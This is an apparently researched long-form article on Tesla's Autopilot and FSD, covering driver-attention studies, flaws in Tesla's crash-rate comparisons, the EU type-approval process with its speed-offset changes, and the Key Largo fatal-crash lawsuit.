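CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) pointed out that looking away does not prove inattention. A driver might sensibly check the screen when the road is empty and straight. The MIT study also covered calm moments around a planned switch to manual driving, not emergencies. It shows that drivers looked at the road less with Autopilot on, but not how many crashes this caused.

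Some of the change happens before drivers have had time to get bored. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, the share of hands-free driving rose by 32% immediately after they switched on Autopilot. The drivers had apparently decided that they no longer needed to hold the wheel.

IIHS gave volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

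*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a 2025 follow-up by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, compared three groups, 29 people in all, who used different versions of Pilot Assist. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with it on. The group with both improved steering and improved reminders spent more than 30% of the time distracted. The researchers had also started recruiting people who drove a lot on highways, so this result does not show that the new reminders failed.

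### How drivers adapt to reminders

The clearest evidence about Tesla's attention reminders comes from *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers lent a 2020 Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used Level 2 automation, and recorded 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The cars checked attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. Their reminders began with a silent message, then escalated to sounds and finally a lockout.

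The cars gave 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles, and 98% of these ended at the silent stage. The pattern changed as the drivers learned the timing:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent-only alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The drivers let the first, silent alert appear more often but responded before it escalated. Around these silent alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points. Once an alert ended, drivers who let go of the wheel did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first. Some had learned to clear the alert with a brief nudge of the wheel and then return to what they were doing.

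In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that if drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that. The sensor's feedback was also misleading, because in about half of the silent alerts for which the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel.

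The same study is good evidence that alerts change drivers' behaviour. Escalated alerts became 64% less frequent per mile, and drivers avoided the later stages because those had consequences. The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence, since one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers measured attention only around the alerts, not over whole trips, so they could not tell whether the drivers had become safer overall.

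A better alert would respond to where the driver is looking and come sooner. When an IIHS tester looked away from the road and held a phone-sized block in both hands, Lexus's Teammate began its visual and audible alerts after four seconds, or about 125 metres at 70 mph. In the highway runs by Bauchwitz and Cummings, a Model 3 at that speed typically went 32 seconds, or about a kilometre, without a hand on the wheel before its first reminder.

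Letting drivers make small steering corrections, which Autopilot discourages, may also help keep them engaged. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports an owner survey in which drivers whose cars allowed corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most people nervous. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and more cautious people may choose those cars, so the difference can't be attributed to the steering alone.

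### Slow takeovers and looking without acting

A driver who responds to an alert may still not look in the most useful place. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023), in *Driver response and recovery*, studied moments when the automation switched itself off. Drivers took shorter looks at the road and glanced back and forth between it and the instruments, probably to find out what had happened. A display that quickly explains the problem could shorten this search.

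In many takeover experiments, the car also warns the driver to take over, which makes the driver's task easier than it may be in a Tesla. Without a warning, the driver has to notice that the car isn't braking and conclude that it won't before moving a foot to the brake.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a Volvo that drove almost perfectly on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

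Some of these drivers had seen the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. The experiment is strong evidence that a driver can pass every check for gaze and hands and still not brake. The 28% figure is not an estimate of how often Tesla drivers would crash, because the researchers arranged an unusually reliable drive followed by a guaranteed failure.

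## Crash-rate statistics

Experiments can show why a supervising driver fails to react, but not how often customers crash. Tesla publishes crash rates that cover billions of miles. On the same types of road, Teslas on FSD have had about half as many airbag crashes per mile as Teslas driven manually, though nobody outside Tesla can tell how much of that difference is due to FSD. Tesla uses the rates to claim that FSD is many times safer than human driving, but they do not support a claim that large.

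### What Tesla counts as a crash

Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety studies the company prepared for European regulators, divides crashes into major and minor collisions. A major collision sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor one does not, but it changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

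The definitions of major and minor crashes can leave out some of the worst ones. If a 1,900 kg car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 48 km/h (30 mph), the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h. Unless an airbag deploys, the crash counts as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian dies.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. If a driver disengages FSD six seconds before impact because it is handling a situation badly, Tesla does not count the collision as an FSD crash.

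Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. The 30-second window can include unrelated crashes, but Tesla could publish its results for both the five-second and 30-second windows, which would show how much the choice affects them.

### "Ten times" and "seven times" safer

Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors in July 2025 that a car using FSD was ten times safer. The figure came from an older report that combined FSD with Autopilot, which people use mainly on motorways. Later that year, Tesla's claimed figure for Autopilot fell to nine times, according to Nedelea's *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* (2025).

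In November 2025 Tesla began publishing separate figures for FSD. It reported 715 major collisions in 3.6 billion North American miles, or one every 5.1 million miles, and gave the US average as one every 699,000 miles (Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025)). Dividing the FSD distance by the US average gives the claimed "7x fewer major collisions".

Teslarati and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) give a fuller set of figures from February 2026:

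| Group | Major collisions | Miles driven | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 16,131 | 35 billion | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 |
| US average | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. The Teslas without them are mostly early Model S cars, not new cars with the features switched off.

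FSD's crash-rate advantage depends on the comparison group. In Tesla's data, the US average crash rate is about eight times FSD's, the rate for early Teslas is six times FSD's, and the rate for Teslas with active safety features is 2.4 times FSD's. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argues that drivers deciding whether to switch FSD on should use the last comparison, because the car will have emergency braking either way. For highways alone, he calculated a ratio of 1.8 from Tesla's November figures.

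By July 2026, Tesla reported 5.5 million miles per major collision on FSD and 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety features, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million and 717,000. In November, Tesla claimed nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026).

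### What Reuters found

In May 2026 Reuters published an examination of these statistics, for which it asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. It found that for its own cars, Tesla had counted crashes that set off an airbag, but for the US average it had used a federal estimate of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag.

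The federal data also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have made a like-for-like comparison. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and found that Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three times. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it.

Tesla still uses the same kind of comparison for its newer claims. Applying the same correction to the seven-times figure reduces it to a little over two. It would also put the average American vehicle at roughly two million miles per airbag crash, close to Tesla's figure for its own cars driven manually with active safety features. This check is rough, but it suggests that most of the headline advantage comes from the mismatch.

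Benedetti's correction fixed only one of the problems, so he did not conclude that FSD was three times safer. Another problem is vehicle age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles, and nearly every carmaker has added features such as emergency braking since the older vehicles were built. Ten of the researchers said this skewed the result. Reuters did not give an age-corrected figure, so it is unclear how much of the advantage left after his correction would remain.

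Ten of the 11 researchers called Tesla's statistics misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation of safety. Ten also objected to describing the comparison as FSD versus human drivers, because a supervised crash rate measures the car and its driver together. Some dismissed Tesla's estimate that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. The estimate assumes that Teslas with FSD replace all American vehicles, including freight trucks and motorcycles.

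Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters, but it had already defended its choice of data on its website. It says there that most crashes in a broader federal database cause only property damage, while another database covers only fatal crashes, so the tow-away data comes closest to its own definition. This is a reasonable argument for using that database, but it doesn't explain why Tesla kept the crashes without airbag deployments. Tesla also says that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the US average look too good. That is a fair point, though it probably matters less for crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

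The website also shows that some of the national figures are estimates. Federal sources do not divide crashes into highway and non-highway the way Tesla does, so Tesla split the US average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in Teslas. The claim of seven times fewer minor collisions than the average driver therefore depends on the assumption that this ratio is the same for other drivers.

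NHTSA did not address the findings when Reuters asked, and referred questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which declined to comment. On 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent NHTSA a letter about the Reuters report (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked whether the agency had ever evaluated the seven-times and ten-times claims or requested the data behind them, and why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its crash reports. They requested answers by 6 July.

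### How road mix can create an advantage

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, because they have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians. A system that people use mostly on motorways will therefore have a low crash rate even if it drives no better than a human driver.

Suppose a system and a human driver are equally skilled. Each has one crash per million miles on highways and three in cities. The system does 90% of its miles on highways, while the human divides them equally:

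- System: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles
- Human: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.0 crashes per million miles

The system appears to reduce crashes by 40%, although switching it on makes no difference on either kind of road.

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined Tesla's quarterly reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, in which Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. But a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles.

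Goodall treated those roads as freeways. In a large national study that recorded people driving their own cars, crashes per mile were about twice as frequent off freeways as on them. He used this ratio to estimate what the crash rates would have been if Autopilot and manual driving had both covered the national mix of roads. For the first quarter of 2021, the adjustment raised Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles and barely changed the manual rate, from 48.8 to 49.5. Over all 11 quarters, it reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot's adjusted rate was slightly higher than that of manual driving.

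Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages. Tesla owners were concentrated between 50 and 70, and few were in the youngest group, which crashes most. With the age distribution of all American drivers, Tesla's crash rates would have been about 11% higher. The adjustment mainly affects comparisons with the national average, because Goodall used the same owner ages for Autopilot and manual driving.

The study is good evidence that road mix explained most of Autopilot's apparent advantage at the time. The 10% figure is less reliable because much of the road data came from the Boston area and some roads with a 55 mph limit are not freeways. The result also does not apply to FSD, which people use far more in cities.

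### FSD by type of road

Tesla has since published data that allows a better comparison for FSD. *Article 39* gives collisions and miles for four types of road in North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures cover only Hardware 4 cars, and the manual figures are for Teslas with active safety features:

| Type of road | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
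|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector (busier local street) | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% | 22% | 33% |
| Local access (such as a residential street) | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% | 4% | 11% |

FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles. At the overall manual rate, there would have been about 970 over the same distance, or 2.5 times as many. But a larger share of FSD's miles were on highways. Using the manual rate for each type of road lowers the expected number to about 750, or 2.0 times FSD's total. Road mix therefore explains part of FSD's advantage, but much less than it did for Autopilot.

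FSD and manual driving differ in more than road type. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose FSD for easier driving. Koopman gives the example that if FSD switches off in sun glare and the driver continues manually, the dangerous miles count as manual driving.

Suppose crashes are five times as frequent in bad conditions, which make up 10% of manual miles but only 2% of FSD miles. FSD would then have a 23% lower crash rate even if it and manual drivers were equally skilled. This difference in conditions would seriously bias the comparison, but it would explain less than half of the difference in Tesla's data.

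The groups may also differ in their cars and drivers. The manual group covers about 25 billion miles in ten months, close to Tesla's estimate for its whole American fleet, so it probably includes many cars that predate Hardware 4. People who pay for FSD may be more careful than other drivers, or live in places with better roads.

The five-second window is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. FSD's crash rate would match the manual rate only if the window had excluded about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as Tesla counted. Missing data could also matter, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. But this can also happen in a manually driven Tesla, so it distorts the comparison with the US average more than the one between FSD and manual driving.

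Several of these biases together could still remove the advantage. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving, and Tesla's data does not rule out that it is. But the difference is large on all four types of road, so the data is modest evidence that supervised FSD does not make airbag crashes more common.

Changes over time provide some further evidence that the software improved. On urban collectors, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, but the 2024 rate is based on only 29 collisions, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

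### The 2017 Autosteer claim

When NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash in January 2017, it reported that airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Tesla later cited this as a government finding that Autopilot reduced crashes.

The consulting firm Quality Control Systems obtained the underlying records through a lawsuit and published a different result in 2019. For many of the cars, the records lacked some of the miles driven before Autosteer was installed. If a group of cars has ten crashes in ten million miles but the records include only five million of those miles, the calculated crash rate is twice the true rate. The missing miles therefore make the crash rate before Autosteer look too high, which makes Autosteer look better.

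The records that included the complete mileage before and after installation gave the opposite result:

| Period | Airbag deployments | Miles | Deployments per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Autosteer | 32 | 42.0 million | 0.76 |
| After Autosteer | 64 | 52.8 million | 1.21 |

In the cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer became available. There were so few crashes that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to more than 100%. These cars may also have differed from the rest, and the records don't show whether the driver was using Autosteer when the airbag went off. The records therefore don't show that Autosteer caused crashes, but they undermine the claim that it prevented 40% of them.

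### Why federal crash counts give no rate

Critics often use the crash reports that Tesla files under the Standing General Order. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* reported what was then a record, but Lambert later reported 236 crashes for July 2026, 14% more. The order does not collect mileage, so these counts do not show whether the crash rate rose. If Tesla owners drove 20% more miles with the systems on in July than in the earlier month, the rate fell.

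In early 2026, owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day on FSD, nearly 30% more than a few months before, according to Drive Tesla Canada. With mileage growing this fast, one would expect the number of crashes to rise even if the software stayed the same.

Counts also can't be used to rank manufacturers, since most of Tesla's competitors learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims. Suppose two companies' systems are each involved in 100 reportable crashes. If one company receives automatic alerts for 90 and the other hears about 30 from customers, the first will appear three times as dangerous. Better telemetry (the data a car sends to its maker) can therefore make a company's record look worse.

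Motorhead looks beyond the totals to airbag crashes. In the first nine months of 2026, federal reports listed 536 such crashes on highways, up 160% from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186%. Motorhead concludes that crashes grew faster than miles driven and that FSD became less safe.

A change in road mix could explain part of the apparent decline. According to the same article, non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. At the 2025 crash rates in *Article 39*, that change alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. The federal reports also include Autopilot. Showing convincingly that FSD got worse would require FSD crashes and miles for the same months, separated by road type.

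### What a fair comparison would need

According to Reuters, Waymo, by contrast, compares its driverless taxis with human-driven cars in the same cities and adjusts for the roads and neighbourhoods where the taxis drive. It uses the same outcome for both groups, such as an airbag deployment or a serious injury. Waymo also describes the weaknesses in its data and publishes results with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals.

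Koopman cites Waymo's estimate that its cars have 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed than its human benchmark. Tesla cannot simply copy the method, because its drivers decide when to use FSD. A comparison of FSD with manual driving would have to match the city, road, hour, weather, age of the car and, ideally, the driver. The best match would be the same person driving the same car on the same stretch of road, with FSD on some days and off on others.

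Tesla already has much of the necessary data. It could release crashes and miles for each software version and type of road, with crashes counted under both the five-second and 30-second windows. If it also released the cars' locations and times, researchers could add weather and daylight to the analysis. Tesla would also need to include crashes it learned about from police, insurers or lawsuits.

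The comparison should also include deaths and injuries. Tesla does not publish a fatality rate for FSD, although it must report fatal crashes to NHTSA. After the Williston crash, Tesla cited a national rate of one death per 94 million miles. At that rate, there would be about 47 deaths over the 4.4 billion FSD miles in the February report. That is enough deaths for researchers to detect a large difference between FSD's fatality rate and the national rate, but they would still have to adjust for roads, drivers and vehicle age.

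A randomised trial would address the problem of drivers choosing to use FSD on easier miles. Tesla could randomly split one million owners without FSD into two equal groups and give one group FSD free for a month. Researchers would count every crash in both groups, whether or not FSD was on. If each car drove 1,000 miles, the group without FSD would have about 250 major collisions at the current manual rate. If the other group used FSD for half its miles, and FSD halved the risk on those miles, it would have about 190. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

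## European approval

Tesla needs type approval to offer FSD in the European Union. This is a national authority's certificate that a design meets common technical rules, and an ordinary approval from one country is valid in all 27 member states. FSD did not fit the common rules, so the Dutch authority, the RDW, could grant only provisional approval, which it did on 10 April 2026. Other countries have been arguing about it since.

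### The steering rules and the exemption

The EU takes many of its car rules from United Nations regulations. The important one for Autopilot was Regulation 79, on steering, which divides automated steering into categories and sets limits for each. One category covers keeping the car in its lane, with a warning if the driver's hands are off the wheel for 15 seconds. Another covers a motorway lane change that the driver starts with the indicator. Neither category covers a car that turns left at a crossroads by itself, even if it does so reliably.

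Regulation 171, in force since 2024, is broader. It covers driver control assistance systems, roughly SAE Level 2, and places more emphasis on keeping the driver engaged. Amendments are extending it towards hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts by itself. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, wrote in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that FSD appears to go beyond even the next set of amendments.

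Tesla therefore also used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for technology that the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country and ask the European Commission to extend it to the whole EU. Other countries may recognise the provisional approval while they wait for the vote on the extension. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

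Other carmakers got hands-free driving approved in Europe before Tesla. Ford used Article 39 for BlueCruise, and BMW has an approval that combines hands-free driving with automated lane changes, as the RDW pointed out in April. Both are for motorways. FSD added city streets and country roads, where a driver with their hands off the wheel has to watch for cyclists, side roads and traffic lights.

A yes vote would have consequences beyond Tesla, because Article 40 of the same law would require the Commission to begin adapting the rules by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that member states would in effect be setting policy for all carmakers in closed meetings, where outsiders have no formal chance to comment. The objection is reasonable, though other countries would still have to agree to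 any change to a UN regulation.

### What the RDW tested

The RDW says it made more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather. Tesla's own testing covered 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and over 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek. Tesla also submitted documents on more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and the exemption.

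For its safety assessment, the RDW compared test cars running FSD in Europe with recent Teslas that met European rules but did not have FSD. This comparison avoids the worst flaw in Tesla's public claims, which compare new Teslas with much older cars. The agency's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis and checked how the company had collected the data.

The comparison still covered too little driving to support many conclusions about serious crashes. The RDW reports 1.8 million kilometres of FSD driving in Europe. Tesla's manually driven cars in North America have about one airbag crash every 3.5 million kilometres. At that rate, the European test driving would produce half a crash on average, or a quarter of a crash if FSD halved the risk, so a record of no crashes or one crash would be consistent with either rate. The data could support conclusions about common events,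 such as hard braking or drifting out of the lane, if the RDW measured them.

European customers could not use FSD before the approval, so the test drivers were not ordinary owners who had spent months getting used to it. This matters because in the American studies of partial automation, drivers became less attentive over the first weeks.

The RDW relied heavily on the car's checks of the driver's eyes and hands. In April the agency wrote that reading a newspaper while driving was neither permitted nor possible, and that the strict monitoring made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it again cited the monitoring, but claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe" as the other systems. The June wording is close to what Article 39 requires.

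Nobody outside the process can check either claim. The RDW has published the amount of testing but not the pass marks, the failures or the results of the comparison, and says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information. Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). The sleeping drivers led an American congressman to ask NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. They are also a reason to want the RDW's monitoring test results in particular, though the European version may be stricter.

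After the approval, the RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". Manual driving at the North American rate would have led to about seven airbag crashes over that distance, and probably fewer on Dutch roads, which are safer. Zero airbag crashes would be encouraging, but the RDW did not define "relevant incidents". In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that the agency had still not needed to intervene.

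### Objections from outside the Netherlands

No second country had followed by 7 May, when the Czech transport ministry published an explanation of why states were holding back, according to evmagazine.eu's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*. On 30 April, ETSC had warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads within weeks. ETSC's main safety concern in May was that drivers would rely too much on a system they still had to supervise, according to its *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*.

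In June ETSC wrote to nearly all the EU's transport ministers. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, it argued that the RDW had to show that FSD has benefits beyond the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires, and that it creates no new risks. ETSC found no public evidence on either point. It also cited videos from Dutch roads and the two open NHTSA investigations of FSD.

The RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, a red-light crash in America does not show that a Dutch Tesla would run a red light, and Tesla's American crash rates are poor evidence for approving FSD in Europe. But the cars have the same kind of cameras, so low sun could blind them as easily in Utrecht as in Arizona.

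On 15 June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given its self-published safety statistics to the RDW and to regulators in Sweden. Most of the researchers Reuters consulted had called those statistics misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). The RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

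Reuters established that Tesla supplied the statistics but did not show that the RDW relied on them. The RDW's description of a European comparison suggests that it had better evidence. It could settle the question by publishing that comparison, even with the software's technical details removed.

Hands-free driving can also delay steering, because a driver with both hands in their lap has to move them to the wheel first, even if they are watching the road. At 80 km/h, a car travels 11 metres every half-second.

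### From 50% to 10%

The objection about speeding changed the product most. FSD's speed offset lets the driver choose how far above the posted limit the car may go. The version the RDW approved in April allowed up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject this setting and a related speed function. Sweden, France and Croatia had also questioned the speeding.

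A simple case shows what is at stake. A pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead in a 50 km/h zone, and the car brakes hard after 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a driver:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (no offset) | 35 m | Stops just in time |
| 55 km/h (10% offset) | 40 m | About 30 km/h |
| 75 km/h (50% offset) | 62 m | About 71 km/h |

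Software would do better in all three cases if it braked sooner than a person does. The smaller offset removes most of the danger in this example, but even a 10% offset turns a near miss into a collision.

Germany made its support conditional on a new name and a 10% cap. Critics had long said that the old name suggested the car drives itself, and American courts and regulators have dealt with the same complaint. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 7 October Tesla had offered to rename the system, and that the German transport minister backed rapid EU-wide approval.

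On 3 November, the RDW approved Tesla's requested changes (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The maximum speed offset fell to 10% and now returns to zero each time the car starts. Other speed-related functions are off by default, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The name Tesla Assisted Driving replaces FSD (Supervised) on the car's screen and in the manual. The update is for Hardware 4 cars.

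Jakobi lists two further restrictions: drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the attention warnings come earlier. Holding the wheel lets a driver take over sooner, but drivers may still keep their hands off it at lower speeds, including in cities, where they have less distance to react but are travelling more slowly.

The reset to zero may matter as much as the cap. Without it, a driver who set an offset and forgot about it would speed on every trip. Now the driver has to choose to speed each time. Neither change helps if the software misreads a speed sign or drives badly within the limit. In October, Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) described both speeding and illegal attempts to pass cyclists, which are unrelated to the offset.

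### Twelve countries and a vote

By 12 June, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had accepted the Dutch approval. In October, Latvia brought the total to ten countries, including the Netherlands. Finland followed on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026), and Italy has since become the twelfth. National authorities can recognise the approval without repeating the RDW's tests. The Finnish agency Traficom, for example, based its assessment on the Dutch decision.

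The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which every member state has a vote, makes the EU-wide decision. The committee discussed FSD at two earlier meetings without voting. Its next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and the draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*).

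Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The population rule gave Germany and France great influence because together they have about a third of the EU's people. If both had opposed Tesla, they could have blocked the approval with the support of two medium-sized countries.

Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on 4 December that France would vote yes. France had been among the most vocal critics of the system's speeding and driver monitoring, and had said in September that it would run its own tests. It has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads. The day before Tabarot's announcement, Musk told shareholders that he expected EU approval within the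 month.

The French decision makes approval likely, but the text of the decision had not been settled at the start of December. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Jakobi cites a Commission letter saying that everyone involved considered further technical changes necessary before the system could be released across Europe.

### What each system can catch

Type approval can catch problems before a customer gets hurt, and it works best on those an examiner can find by reading the settings or repeating a test. For example, an examiner can see a 50% speed offset in the menu, cover the cabin camera, or drive into artificial fog twenty times and time the warning.

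The offset also shows that one authority's approval is not enough. The RDW had 18 months to consider the setting and accepted it, but Tesla changed it because other countries had votes. American states have no comparable vote on whether a Tesla goes on sale.

Rare errors are much harder to find beforehand. NHTSA's poor-visibility case is based on nine known crashes in a fleet that has driven more than four billion miles on FSD. At that rate, the chance of even one such crash in the RDW's 1.8 million kilometres would be about 1 in 400. If the true number of crashes were ten times as high, the chance would still be only 1 in 40. The repeated red-light failures at one junction in Maryland would also be hard to find, because a test driver in Europe would have to come across a junction that causes the same error.

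The American system can find such errors because millions of customers drive the cars, but it finds them late. NHTSA opened its poor-visibility case almost 11 months after the death in Rimrock and had published no finding by December 2026.

Software updates involve a similar trade-off. Tesla can send them to American owners without prior approval, so both corrections and new mistakes reach drivers quickly. In Europe, the RDW assessed even the November changes, which made the system more cautious, before Tesla could send them out. It concluded that the changes did not require an amended approval.

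European authorities publish less than their US counterparts about cars already on the road. Tesla reports monthly to the RDW, which has released only brief summaries. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, though often with the most useful parts removed. The EU also has no equivalent of the NTSB. Police or a national investigator may look into a crash involving a Tesla on Assisted Driving, but no EU-wide agency is responsible for reconstructing it and informing other member states of what the car and driver did.

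## Court and advertising cases

Tesla tells customers that they are driving at all times, and this has often protected the company in American courts. But in August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash, even though it put most of the blame on a distracted driver. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department ruled that the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving had misled buyers.

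### The crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S on Autopilot along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked off the road. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

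Both sides agreed that McGee had been distracted. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that he had also been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. McGee also testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected the car to brake for anything in front of it. He settled separately with Angulo and Benavides's family, who took Tesla to trial.

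### Three missing features and a warning

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reported. She let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla had designed the car badly and failed to warn of the danger. She also let them seek punitive damages, writing that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life", but she left that decision to the jury.

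Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, the jury must judge a 2019 car by what was technically possible in 2019.

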